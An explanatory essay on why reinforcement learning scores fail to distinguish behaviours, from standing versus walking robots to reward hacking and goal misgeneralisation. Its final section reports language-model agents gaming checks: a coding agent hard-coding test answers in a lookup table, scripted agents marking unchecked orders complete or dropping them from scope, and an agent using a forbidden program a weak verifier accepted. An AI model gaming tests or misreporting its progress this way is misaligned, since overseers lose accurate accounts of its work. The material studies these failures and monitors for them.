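The difference is clear in the column for the walking reward, which, normalised separately, is 0 for the standing robot and 1 for the walking one. Reporting each term separately takes little extra computation, since the program has to calculate the terms anyway. Gymnasium's *Humanoid*, a widely used simulation of a two-legged robot, returns the individual reward terms alongside the total. MO-Gymnasium's *mo humanoid* makes the reward itself a pair of numbers, one for forward speed and one for the penalty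 for the robot's actions. But separate reporting only helps with properties that have their own term. In the vase example, the designer's reward had no term for the vase, so a breakdown would look the same for both routes.

### Constant bonuses

The standing robot scores well because the reward for staying upright is much larger than the reward for walking. Without the upright reward, it would score 0. Gymnasium's humanoid task, a real benchmark, has the same structure. Its stated goal is to walk forward as fast as possible without falling. By default, the robot earns 5 for each step on which its torso is at a healthy height, plus 1.25 times its forward speed, minus small penalties for effort and contact forces. Over 1,000 steps, standing still earns almost 5,000, while walking at one metre per second adds only 1,250.

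*Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) criticises how researchers had measured progress on an earlier version of this task. Some counted the episodes an algorithm needed to reach a return of 2,500, and others used 5,280. A robot can pass the first threshold by standing still for just over half an episode. The paper argues that neither threshold is meaningful for locomotion and uses 6,000 instead.

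The same high return can also come from very different combinations of survival and speed. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean return of 5,288 for one trained humanoid. Leaving the penalties aside, a robot could earn this by creeping forward at 0.23 metres per second for the whole 15-second episode, covering about 3.5 metres. It could also earn it by running at 3 metres per second and falling after 604 steps, having covered about 27 metres. The return alone does not show which of these the robot did, or whether it did something in between.

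The bonus affects training as well as reporting. In the random-search experiments, it led the algorithm to policies that stood still for a thousand steps. The researchers subtracted the bonus during training and kept the standard reward for evaluation. But removing the bonus can also cause problems. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) compared bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 for a simulated walker and found that 1 worked best. With no bonus the walker tended to fall forward, and with a bonus of 5 it tended to stand still. Designers still use such bonuses. *HuMBLE* (2026), a method for teaching robots to move from human motion data, includes a constant survival reward to discourage episodes from ending early.

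### Clipping and saturation

Atari games award points on very different scales, so many training programs clip each reward to the range from −1 to 1. Clipping lets the same training settings work across games. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) points out that it also makes a reward of 1 and a reward of 1,000 identical to the agent.

*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) uses Ms. Pac-Man as an example, listing a pellet at 25 points and a ghost at 100 or more. After clipping, each is worth 1. Suppose one agent eats 20 pellets, and another eats 10 pellets and 10 ghosts. They score 500 and at least 1,250 points, but both have a clipped return of 20. If the first agent eats one more pellet, its clipped return is higher than the second agent's. So clipping individual rewards can reverse the ranking of agents, which normalising the return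 cannot do.

In the paper's experiments, an agent trained on clipped rewards showed no preference for ghosts over pellets. An agent trained on the original rewards with Pop-Art, which rescales values inside the training update, learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. However, without clipping, the agent did worse on some games because the original rewards gave it a different problem to solve. Clipping can therefore help, but it also changes which behaviours the agent has reason to prefer.

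A saturating reward term stops growing beyond some level. In the hurdle task of *HumanoidBench* (2024), a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid, the speed term reaches its maximum at 5 metres per second, so a robot running at 8 metres per second gets no more from it than one running at 5. This seems reasonable, since the stated objective is to keep the speed close to 5, but the reward does not discourage going much faster. The same task multiplies the reward by 0.1 on any step when the robot is touching a wall. A light brush and a violent crash therefore reduce the reward by the same factor per step, although the difference would matter a great deal on a real robot.

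Thresholds have a similar effect. In another of the benchmark's tasks, the robot has to move its hand to a target. It gets a bonus of 5 when the hand is within one metre and a further 10 when it is within five centimetres. Nothing else in the reward depends on that distance, so the robot gets the same bonus with its hand 90 centimetres away as with its hand six centimetres away, even though most of the reaching happens between those distances.

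### Score ceilings

The task itself can cap the total reward. If a robot earns 1 for each step it balances a pole, and the episode ends after 1,000 steps, the most it can earn is 1,000. A robot that holds the pole almost still gets the same 1,000 as one that swings it wildly but never drops it.

Researchers also impose ceilings on purpose. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) describes a capped version of the human-normalised score:

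capped score = max(min(normalised score, 1), 0)

In Breakout, the reference scores are 1.7 for a random agent and 30.5 for a human. An agent that scores 400 has a normalised score of 13.8, which could dominate an average over many games. With the cap, this agent and one that scores 31 both count as 1, so the difference between them no longer affects the average. The cap suits a researcher who wants to know in how many games an agent reaches human level, but it hides any progress beyond that level.

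Cilan and Özgövde (2025), in *UBCL*, give different behaviours the same maximum deliberately. They train an agent to play a game in a requested style, which they describe by six numbers for properties such as aggression and mobility. At each step, the agent's reward is 10 times the reduction in the distance between its current style and the target, divided by the length of the target vector. The agent starts at zero on every property, so when the rewards are added up, the intermediate distances cancel:

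return = 10 × (1 − final distance to target / length of target)

A perfect match earns 10 for every style. Without the division, targets with larger numbers would offer larger returns, and the agent would prioritise learning extreme styles over moderate ones. With the division, however, an aggressive fighter and a peaceful coin collector can both earn 10, so the return measures how closely an agent matched its target but doesn't identify the target.

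Agents with the same target can also earn the same reward for different behaviour. Suppose the target is 0.6 for aggression and 0.8 for mobility. One agent ends at 0.6 and 0.3, so it moves around too little. Another ends at 0.1 and 0.8, so it is not aggressive enough. Both are 0.5 away from a target of length 1, so both earn a reward of 5.

### Averages that hide variability

Most papers report an average over many episodes. *Beyond Expected Return* (Flageat, Lim and Cully, 2023) gives the example of two robots that cook breakfast. One makes a perfect breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs the other 15%. The other makes a slightly worse breakfast every day. If a perfect breakfast is worth 10, a burnt one 0 and the reliable robot's breakfast 8.5, both robots have an expected return of 8.5. Flageat and colleagues think most users would prefer the reliable one.

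They recommend subtracting a penalty for variability:

adjusted score = average return − α × spread

The user chooses α according to how much consistency matters. The suggested measure of spread is the median absolute deviation (the median distance of the returns from their median), because a few unusual episodes have little influence on it.

However, the median absolute deviation's insensitivity to unusual episodes is a weakness when those episodes are the problem. The unreliable cook's median return is 10, and 85% of its returns are exactly 10, so its median absolute deviation is 0. The suggested alternative, the distance between the first and third quartiles, is also 0. The standard deviation is about 3.6, which does reflect the burnt eggs. For rare but serious failures, it would be better to use the standard deviation or simply report how often the failure happens.

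Subtracting α times the spread from the average return works better when returns vary more evenly, but the ranking can depend heavily on α, which the user has to choose. Flageat and colleagues tested four algorithms on two simulated robots, with 10 training runs for each algorithm and 256 episodes for each trained policy. On a four-legged robot with noisy actions, the algorithm SAC had an average return of 6,752 and a spread of 119. A method trained to be both good and consistent had an average of 4,790 and a spread of 0.55. From these figures, the consistent method scores higher once α exceeds about 17. The paper uses an α of 2,000, which gives SAC an adjusted score of about −232,000.

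Even a perfectly steady return does not guarantee steady behaviour. Flageat and colleagues point out that a robot might take a different path through the kitchen every morning and still succeed each time. That could be dangerous for a person used to its habits.

Averaging over training runs can also hide differences. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* averages five training runs, with 50 test episodes each, into one score per task. If four runs of the walking task produced robots that walked and one produced a robot that stood, the average normalised return would be 0.996. *ANO* includes the interquartile mean among its summary statistics. This mean drops the lowest and highest quarter of the scores, so here it would exclude the standing robot and give 1.00.

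### How many episodes a small gap needs

When returns vary between episodes, a small gap may be hard to tell from chance. For two agents with the same standard deviation σ and a true gap δ, a standard formula gives the number of episodes needed per agent:

n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a gap when none exists. The value 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning the test detects a real gap of size δ four times out of five. With σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.02, n is about 392. Halving the gap to 0.01 raises n to about 1,570.

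Normalisation does not change the number of episodes needed, because it shrinks σ and δ by the same factor. The standing and walking robots are easier to tell apart than their gap of 0.02 suggests, because their returns never vary, so one episode of each is enough. The 392 episodes are only enough to compare two particular trained agents. Showing that one training algorithm is better than another also requires several training runs of each.

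Tests on real robots are usually much smaller. Snyder and colleagues note that researchers often have only 10 to 60 trials to evaluate a robot that handles objects. If σ is 0.1, such a test can reliably detect gaps no smaller than about 0.13 with 10 trials per robot, or about 0.05 with 60.

Snyder and colleagues developed a test that can stop early to save trials. It begins with an evidence score of 1. After each pair of trials, the program multiplies the score by 1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀), where r₁ and r₀ are the two robots' results on a scale from 0 to 1 and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen using earlier trials. If the score reaches 20, the researcher concludes that the first robot is better. If the first robot is not better, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

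The paper applies the test to agents trained with two algorithms, SAC and TD3, on several simulated tasks. On the humanoid task, where the mean returns were 5,043 and 5,288, the test distinguished the agents after 89 trials of each. On a pole-balancing task with a maximum return of 1,000, the means were 1,000 and 998, and 1,000 trials were not enough to distinguish them. The paper explains that both agents reach the maximum, although a mean of 998 implies that TD3 fell short at least occasionally. The test also contributes to the result because it makes very few assumptions about how returns vary. Even a constant gap of 0.002 would take about 1,500 trials to raise the evidence score to 20.

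A more detailed score can reduce the number of trials needed to compare robots. Snyder and colleagues note that a robot that completes 90% of a task and one that never moves both have a success rate of 0. In one simulated task, emptying out vegetables, their test needed 38 trials per robot when it gave partial credit for completed subtasks. The most efficient test based only on success or failure needed 154. Across five simulated tasks, the totals were 598 trials with partial credit and 1,280 without it.

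Running more episodes can reveal a small difference in reward, but the number required by the formula grows without limit as δ approaches 0. If the designer removes the 0.02 reward for walking, the standing robot and the walking robot both earn 1,000 in every episode, and running more episodes can't distinguish them.

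## Same score, different behaviour in simulated robots and games

The standing and walking robots are a made-up example, but researchers have found similar cases in standard simulators. In each case, people care about some feature of the behaviour that has little or no effect on the score.

### Humanoids that score well without walking

In a human study for *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers watched 257 clips of simulated robots on 22 tasks. The robots had been trained on rewards written by language models. The researchers used five-point scales to rate completion (how fully the robot did the task) and naturalness (how closely the robot's way of doing it matched what they expected). The clips appeared in random order, with no indication of which method had produced each one.

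Sixty-seven of the clips showed a humanoid trying to walk or crawl. *HumanoidBench* describes the walking task as keeping a forward speed close to 1 metre per second without falling, and the crawling task as keeping the same speed inside a tunnel. The benchmark's own reward, which the study calls the reference reward, multiplies terms for posture, speed and low effort. The posture terms measure whether the robot stands upright in the walking task, and whether its body is low and inside the tunnel in the crawling task.

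Nine of the 67 policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The robots flailed their way forward. Across the humanoid clips, 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible, and the raters marked all 73 as high-confidence.

To test whether the strange gaits were a quirk of reinforcement learning, the researchers also wrote two control programs by hand. One made the robot hop while facing backwards, and the other made it rock in place. Both earned a reference reward comparable to that of the nine learned policies. The reward therefore doesn't capture how the robot moves, including which way it faces and whether it takes steps. To compare training methods, the paper instead grades these tasks by average forward speed. A robot that rocks in place should score poorly on this measure because it covers no ground, but one that hops along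 at 1 metre per second while facing backwards would still get full marks.

The study shows that flailing, hopping backwards and rocking can all score about the same, and that a high score is poor evidence of walking. It does not directly compare a good walker with a bad one, because none of the high-scoring clips showed a natural gait.

A more worrying case comes from Assistax, a set of simulated care tasks such as feeding and tooth-brushing. One robot arm learned to scratch a patient's itch and earned at least 75% of the reference reward. At one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The reference reward includes terms for force, but the return adds up rewards over 1,000 steps, so it doesn't capture peak force, and a brief spike probably lowers the total only slightly. The robot did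 poorly on a separate Assistax reward based on human preferences.

The table shows how closely the ratings agreed with each other and with the benchmark scores. The figures are rank correlations, which are 1 when two measures put the clips in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

| Comparison | Completion | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| One rater with the other | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| Ratings with score, all clips | 0.58 | 0.47 |
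| Meta-World (robot arm tasks) | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Gym MuJoCo (simple moving robots) | 0.57 | not rated |
| Assistax | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| HumanoidBench | 0.26 | too uniform to calculate |

A low correlation does not always mean that the score is wrong. On a scale from 0 to 1, the humanoids had an average score of 0.33 but an average completion rating of only 0.10, because the raters did not regard the movement as walking or crawling. On Assistax, the average score was 0.24 and the average rating was higher, at 0.45. The arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose, but the raters often couldn't see whether the tool was touching the right place, so the score may well have been more accurate than their ratings. A vision-language model that judged the same kind of footage also had trouble judging good policies. On high-scoring clips, its ratings differed from the score by about 0.42 on average,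 compared with about 0.23 for the human raters.

The study is too small to estimate how common these failures are. Both raters helped write the paper and knew the study's purpose, and they overlapped on only 24 clips for completion and 17 for naturalness. The 95% confidence interval for the completion correlation on Assistax runs from 0.00 to 0.76, and the humanoid results cover only two tasks. All nine high-scoring humanoids had unnatural gaits, but even if they were independent samples, that result would be consistent with a true share as low as 72%. The hand-written programs are stronger evidence than the ratings, because raters aren't needed to establish that a robot rocking in place is not walking.

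### Controllers that use only extreme actions

A policy can also earn a normal return while treating the robot's motors very roughly. In most simulated robot tasks, the policy sends each motor a command anywhere between −1 and 1. In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) restricted the policy to the two extremes, full power in one direction or the other, which engineers call bang-bang control. They compared it with ordinary policies using four training algorithms and eight tasks, including running, walking and balancing a pole on a cart.

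The restricted policies generally matched the returns of the ordinary ones. The ordinary policies also drifted towards the extremes on their own, particularly when spinning an object with a finger, walking on two legs and running on four.

Control theory helps explain why. Suppose that, at a given moment, an action a changes the expected future reward by k × a, and the reward function charges a cost c(a) for the action. The best action is the one that maximises

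k × a − c(a), with a between −1 and 1.

The answer depends on the cost:

| Cost of an action | Best action | If k = 0.6 | If k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Full power in the direction of k | 1 | 1 |
| Its size | Nothing if k is between −1 and 1, otherwise full power | 0 | 1 |
| Its square | k/2, limited to the range from −1 to 1 | 0.3 | 0.75 |

If the reward doesn't penalize actions, full power is the best action even when pushing helps only slightly. Six of the eight tasks had no such penalty. The formula assumes that motor forces affect the robot's motion linearly and that the controller can react continuously, but Seyde and colleagues found that the simulators' short time steps were close enough to continuous control.

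The exceptions fit this account fairly well. One of the pole-balancing tasks includes a penalty for large actions, so its reward does distinguish the two kinds of controller. The restricted policy could swing the pole up and keep it balanced, but it couldn't push gently, so it kept incurring the penalty and earned a lower return. The restricted policy also did worse with one algorithm on the finger task and with another on the pole tasks, which Seyde and colleagues attribute to training difficulties.

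The returns may also have been equal because extreme actions move a robot around more during training, which might help the restricted policy find good behaviour sooner and make up for its lack of fine control. To separate these effects, Seyde and colleagues had new policies imitate a fully trained ordinary policy. Imitators limited to extreme actions did about as well as unrestricted ones on every task except the humanoid, so on most tasks the original policy's finer adjustments added little to its return.

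The reward doesn't account for the strain of constantly switching the motors between extremes, which can wear out or damage a real robot. Seyde and colleagues ran all their experiments in simulation, so they did not measure this damage. They tested the policies with altered masses and friction, delayed signals and noisy sensors, and the two kinds of controller were about equally robust, probably because the robot's body smooths out the abrupt commands. A robustness test can therefore miss the difference between the controllers, as the return does, even though a plot of the motor commands would make it obvious.

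Penalising large actions is an obvious remedy, but on tasks where rewards were rare, ordinary policies then learned to save effort instead of exploring and ended up with a return of zero.

### Gaits that do not respond to sensors

Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, went further and removed the sensors from the policy altogether. Their robots move to a fixed rhythm. The target position of joint i at time t is

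qᵢ(t) = aᵢ × sin(θᵢ(t) + φᵢ) + bᵢ

where aᵢ sets the size of the swing, bᵢ its centre and φᵢ its timing relative to the other joints. The angle θᵢ advances at one speed while the joint is in one half of its cycle and at another speed in the other half. A search algorithm adjusts these numbers, about a dozen in all, to increase the return. A simple motor controller still reads the joint positions to keep each joint near its target, but nothing the robot senses can change the rhythm.

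Raffin and colleagues compared these oscillators with several reinforcement learning algorithms on five standard tasks. The table gives the average return over ten training runs for three of the algorithms, which train neural networks that do respond to sensors.

| Task | Oscillators | DDPG | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,235 | 265 | 796 | 4,514 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,400 | 11,267 | 1,770 | 10,538 |
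| Hopper | 1,241 | 1,240 | 1,817 | 4,039 |
| Swimmer | 356 | 25 | 334 | 240 |
| Walker | 1,508 | 563 | 1,817 | 3,192 |

On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the average returns of the oscillators and DDPG differ by a single point, even though the oscillators move the robot in a fixed rhythm and the DDPG policy adjusts its movements to what it senses. The averages also hide a difference in reliability. The reported standard errors imply that returns typically varied by about 95 points between oscillator runs and about 390 between DDPG runs.

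Cherep and colleagues cite this paper as a case where a simple policy matches a learned one on the outcome but behaves differently. That is true of the weaker learning algorithms, but SAC, the strongest algorithm, beat the oscillators on four of the five tasks, often by a factor of three or more, so the return did distinguish SAC from the oscillators.

Raffin and colleagues then interfered with one sensor by adding noise or fixing its reading at 0 or 5. SAC's performance fell rapidly and the other learned policies also got worse, but the oscillators were unaffected. A good gait did not require the sensor, since a version of SAC trained with noise on that sensor learned to ignore it. The ordinary version had learned to depend on it, but this dependence does not affect the return as long as the sensor works.

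The oscillators' performance dropped when Raffin and colleagues pushed the robots at random about 50 times per episode, because a robot that can't sense a push can't correct for it. Which kind of gait is better therefore depends on whether the designer expects faulty sensors or rough handling.

They also tried a real cat-sized, four-legged robot with springs in its joints. The reward was the distance it covered in five seconds. In simulation, SAC was faster, at 0.81 metres per second against 0.55 for the oscillators. On the real robot, SAC reached only 0.04 and the oscillators 0.36. The simulated scores had ranked the two in the wrong order, rather than tying them. SAC had learned rapid, jerky commands that the real motors couldn't follow well and that could damage them. The reward had no term for smoothness, but the oscillators produce smooth commands by design.

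This is the hardware evidence that the bang-bang experiments lacked, although it comes from one robot and ten test episodes. Raffin and colleagues also deliberately left out the usual precautions, such as varying the simulated physics during training or adding reward terms for smooth movement. A developer who took these precautions would probably see a smaller gap.

### Two versions of one hopping task

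*Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) tested whether a designer can use returns to tell which training algorithm is better at hopping, even if returns reveal little about how the robot moves. It used two popular versions of Hopper, one from Gym and the other from the DeepMind Control Suite. In both, the robot has to hop forward without falling over.

The Gym version has the same kind of reward as the Gymnasium humanoid, including a bonus for staying upright, and ends the episode when the robot falls. The DeepMind version gives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and a robot that falls stays on the ground earning 0 until the 1,000 steps are over. The DeepMind robot also has an extra joint.

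Voelcker and colleagues trained agents 30 times for each setting. On the Gym version of the hopping task, SAC solved the task, and MBPO and ALM, which train a model of the environment along with the policy, did as well or better. On the DeepMind version, SAC struggled, while MBPO and ALM earned no reward. A researcher who tested only on Gym would conclude that a learned model helps with hopping, the opposite of what the DeepMind results suggest.

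Early termination seemed a likely cause, so Voelcker and colleagues also ran the Gym version without it. MBPO struggled, but SAC and ALM earned about as much as before, so the difference between the benchmarks has more than one cause. Some algorithms with learned models fail on the DeepMind version, but a newer one, TD-MPC2, does well on it.

Later work found the same split on other robots. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (2024) tested MBPO on 15 DeepMind tasks with the settings that had worked in Gym. Without the training updates that use the model's synthetic data, MBPO becomes SAC, so the paper attributes MBPO's failures to those updates. According to *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025), MBPO and ALM consistently beat their base algorithms on six Gym tasks but did no better than an untrained random policy on seven of the 15 DeepMind tasks. Extensive tuning did not fix the problem.

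The most direct case of a score failing to register a behaviour came from DIAYN, an algorithm meant to learn a set of different skills without any task reward. Its training signal depends on how easily a classifier can tell from the robot's states which skill it is using. This produced a variety of hopping movements in the original Gym experiment, but Voelcker and colleagues got poses in the DeepMind version. For almost all the skills they examined, the robot moved into position within the first 50 to 100 steps and then held still.

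This training signal does not measure motion. The classifier only has to tell behaviours apart, so distinct poses score as well as distinct movements. In Gym, episodes ended after a fall, which ruled out many of the easy poses, so part of the result that people credited to the algorithm came from this detail of the benchmark.

### When two goals coincide in training

In all these cases, the score leaves out some information about the behaviour. Two policies can also get the same score, even if the reward function is exactly right, because they differ only in situations that never arise in training, as with the robots and the shut kitchen door.

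*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game that became the standard example. A character starts at the far left of each level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. An agent that seeks the coin and one that just runs to the right behave the same way on these levels, so no reward function could distinguish them there.

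Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels of this kind and then moved the coin to random places. The agents could still avoid enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from reward misspecification, in which the unwanted behaviour scores highly. Here the reward was still correct, so the agents scored poorly once the coin moved.

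A single score can make even this failure look like partial success. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a similar experiment in which the agent got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The coin often lies on or near the route to the end, so an agent can collect it without seeking it. The paper suggests that the gap of 3.63 percentage points may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

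Langosco and colleagues found that the agents did much better when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. A rough calculation shows how small the difference in average return can be. The coin is worth 10. Suppose a perfect coin-seeker always gets it, while an agent that runs right gets it on every ordinary level and on 59% of the altered ones. The second agent's average return is

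10 × (0.98 + 0.02 × 0.59) = 9.92.

On the altered levels themselves, however, the comparison is 10 against 5.9, and training can use that difference even though those levels are rare.

How much variety is needed depends on the task. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which reproduced the CoinRun result, found that spreading the training coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese in the top right corner. When the cheese could appear in a small area around the corner, the mouse still tended to head for the corner. It stopped relying on the location only when the area was quite large.

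Working out what such an agent has learned instead is difficult. The CoinRun agent might have learned to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, which suggests it had learned to move right. But the part of the network that predicts future reward had learned a different proxy for the coin. It gave its highest values just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them.

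In another maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. That was a mistake only if the designer cared about shape rather than colour, and the training levels contained no information about which mattered.

### How more capable agents turn a gap into a preference

The agents in these experiments either missed a distinction between behaviours or happened to adopt the unintended one. An older experiment shows what can happen as agents get better at finding gaps in the reward function. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) simulated cars joining a motorway from a side road. A trained policy controlled the merging car, and a model of human driving controlled the others. The designer wanted short journeys, but the reward was the average speed of all the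 cars.

Average speed leaves out how a delay is shared among drivers. Suppose ten cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, the others slow down a little, and all 11 travel at 18 metres per second. If it stops on the side road, the other ten travel at 20 metres per second and the average across all 11 is 18.2, so the reward differs by about 1%. But over a kilometre, merging gives every driver a 56-second journey, whereas stopping gives ten drivers a 50-second journey and leaves the eleventh stuck.

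In Pan and colleagues' experiments, small neural networks learned to merge, while larger ones learned to stop the car. Once the network passed a certain size, the reward rose sharply and performance on the designer's true objective fell sharply. Stopping the car earned a higher reward than merging regardless of network size, but a small network probably couldn't learn to exploit this flaw in using average speed as the reward, so it behaved well partly because of its limitations.

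They also varied how precisely the policy could control a car's acceleration. As control became finer, the reward used in training stayed roughly constant while performance on the true objective got worse.

The same thing happened in a simulated epidemic, where the policy set the level of social restrictions. Its reward covered public health and the economy but left out political cost. When the policy received more accurate information about infections, it earned a similar reward but did slightly worse when Pan and colleagues included political cost. Larger networks also imposed restrictions earlier, when the public could see few signs of infection.

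Pan and colleagues tested nine faulty rewards across four environments. With five of the rewards, the true objective got worse as agents became more capable, and in four of those five cases the behaviour changed abruptly. Only the traffic reward based on average speed was negatively correlated with the true objective. Reward hacking also occurred with rewards that correlated strongly with the true objective, so a high correlation gives little protection when an agent can search for cases where the two differ.

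*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 surprises of this kind, 16 of them new. In one, an agent sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game to appear successful. We can't tell from a set of striking cases how often such behaviour occurs, and greater capability does not always make it worse.

In one experiment, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. The true objective was the game's score. Larger networks flew more skilfully, survived longer and collected more points by passing checkpoints, so the faulty reward did no harm. But some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game went on, and they earned a high reward for surviving without shooting, though they never flew anywhere.

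## Same score, different behaviour in language-model agents

Simulated robots usually earn a reward at every step, so a difference in behaviour has many chances to affect the return. A language-model agent works by writing text and using software tools, and it often gets a single reward at the end of the task. A verifier, which is a program or model that checks the result, issues this reward:

reward = 1 if the final answer or final state passes every check, otherwise 0

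This is an outcome reward, like the one for correct results in DeepSeek-R1's training. Every accepted result scores 1 and every failure scores 0, regardless of how the agent reached it.

### Repairing the bug or the test case

Suppose a calendar program returns 29 days in February for every year divisible by 4. That is wrong for 1900, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. A developer asks an agent to fix the bug and supplies three tests: 28 days in 1900, 28 in 2023 and 29 in 2024. The table shows three possible repairs and what each returns for two untested years.

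| Repair | Visible tests passed | Days in 2000 (should be 29) | Days in 2100 (should be 28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the full rule for century years | 3 of 3 | 29 | 28 |
| Adds a special case for 1900 | 3 of 3 | 29 | 29 (wrong) |
| Treats no century year as a leap year | 3 of 3 | 28 (wrong) | 28 |

All three repairs earn a reward of 1. If the developer kept 2000 and 2100 as hidden tests, the full rule would pass both and the other two repairs would pass one each. Those two would still have the same visible and hidden scores, so the developer would have to read the code to see that the special case hard-codes a tested answer, while the incomplete rule is an ordinary mistake.

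Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, report an extreme case of hard-coding. They gave coding agents written specifications and visible tests for 30 pieces of software, including a compiler, which translates programs into instructions a computer can run. OpenAI's coding agent Codex ran the test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" looked up each test program in the table and returned the stored result. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

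Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The program managing the run selected versions by visible score, so it chose the lookup table, which scored higher than the compiler but was useless.

### Three episodes with the same score

Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built an environment in which honest failure and manipulation can produce identical numbers. The agent has to check a set of orders against delivery records. For each order, it records what was delivered and cites the evidence, and at the end it submits a report. It can see this score:

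visible score = orders marked complete / orders in scope

The scope is the list of orders the report covers. The agent's tools let it remove orders from the scope and mark an order complete without checking it. True progress, which the agent cannot see, is the share of required orders that have a correct entry.

Kezendirane scripted three episodes with six required orders each:

- **Honest failure:** the agent records all six orders but gets two quantities wrong and leaves out some of the evidence for a third. It marks all six complete.
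- **Unsupported completion:** the agent handles three orders correctly, ignores the rest and marks all six complete.
- **Scope exclusion:** the agent handles three orders correctly and removes the other three from the scope.

| Episode | Visible score | True progress | Gap | Visible score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest failure | 6/6 = 1.0 | 3/6 = 0.5 | 0.5 | 6/6 = 1.0 |
| Unsupported completion | 6/6 = 1.0 | 3/6 = 0.5 | 0.5 | 3/6 = 0.5 |
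| Scope exclusion | 3/3 = 1.0 | 3/6 = 0.5 | 0.5 | 3/6 = 0.5 |

Even someone who knew the true progress could not tell these episodes apart by their scores. The agent's report would not help much either, because the agent overstates the accuracy of its work after the honest failure, while its report after scope exclusion is literally true.

The last column shows the visible score after a counterfactual repair, in which a program takes the final state of the episode, undoes one kind of manipulation and recalculates the score. If the score falls, manipulation had inflated it. Removing the completion marks from orders without evidence lowers the score for unsupported completion to 3/6. Putting the missing orders back in scope lowers the score for scope exclusion to 3/6 as well. The honest failure keeps its score of 1.0 because all six orders are still in scope and each has an entry that cites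 real evidence.

The program also replays the agent's actions one by one to find attempts at manipulation that did not affect the final score. For example, an agent might mark an order complete too early and then handle it properly. The mark is justified by the end of the episode, so the repair leaves the score unchanged.

A repair only works against the kinds of manipulation the designer has thought of. Suppose there are four required orders, and the agent completes two of them plus two that nobody requested. Its visible score is 4/6, or 0.67, but its true progress is 0.5. Neither of the repairs above changes the score. A third repair, which removes the extra orders from the scope, lowers it to 2/4. The labels also describe only actions, so an agent that misunderstood which orders it had to handle gets the same label as one that dropped them to raise its score.

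Kezendirane then had a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, attempt the task 60 times without a script. Manipulation raised the score in 12 episodes, but 29 honest failures also ended with a visible score above true progress. Treating every inflated score as manipulation would therefore have flagged more honest episodes than manipulative ones. With an even smaller model, 160 of 162 honest failures had a visible score below true progress, because the agent did correct work without marking it complete. Kezendirane also used language models to monitor the 60 episodes. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite flagged 9 of 14 manipulation attempts and 1 of 35 honest failures. With the same prompt, Llama 3.1 8B, the model that had attempted the task, flagged 4 of the manipulation attempts and none of the honest failures.

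### Verifiers that reward failures and reject solutions

Outcome rewards also depend on the verifier being right. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) examined TMax, a collection of about 14,400 artificial tasks used to train agents that operate a computer by typing commands. Each task has an instruction, a simulated computer and a verifier.

Yao and colleagues had GPT-5.4 check these materials for faults without running the tasks. It judged only 35.8% of the tasks sound. In 40.4%, the verifier was weak enough that an agent could pass without solving the task. The rest had other faults, such as a verifier that contradicted the instruction or a file that gave away the answer.

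These judgements are uncertain. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, reviewed 120 of the tasks without seeing GPT-5.4's verdicts. It found faults in 94 of the 105 tasks that GPT-5.4 had called faulty, but confirmed only 6 of the 15 that GPT-5.4 had called sound. The true share of sound tasks may therefore be lower than 35.8%. The audit also does not measure how often agents received a wrong reward, since an agent can solve a task honestly even if its verifier is weak.

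Yao and colleagues did find wrong rewards in both directions when they read individual attempts:

| Task | What the agent did | What the verifier did | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a C++ program that finds the fastest route between two data centres | Used a separate Python program, which the instructions forbade, because the C++ program kept timing out | Checked that the C++ program existed and the answer was right, but never ran the program | 1 |
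| Write a replacement for a program that compares software version numbers | Wrote a program that reports a match for every input | Compared it with the original, which was broken and did the same | 1 |
| Calculate a probability from a given formula | Gave the correct value, 0.664799 | Expected 0.664815 | 0 |
| Repair a text-processing program | Produced exactly the right output | Searched the code for a function name that the instructions did not mention | 0 |

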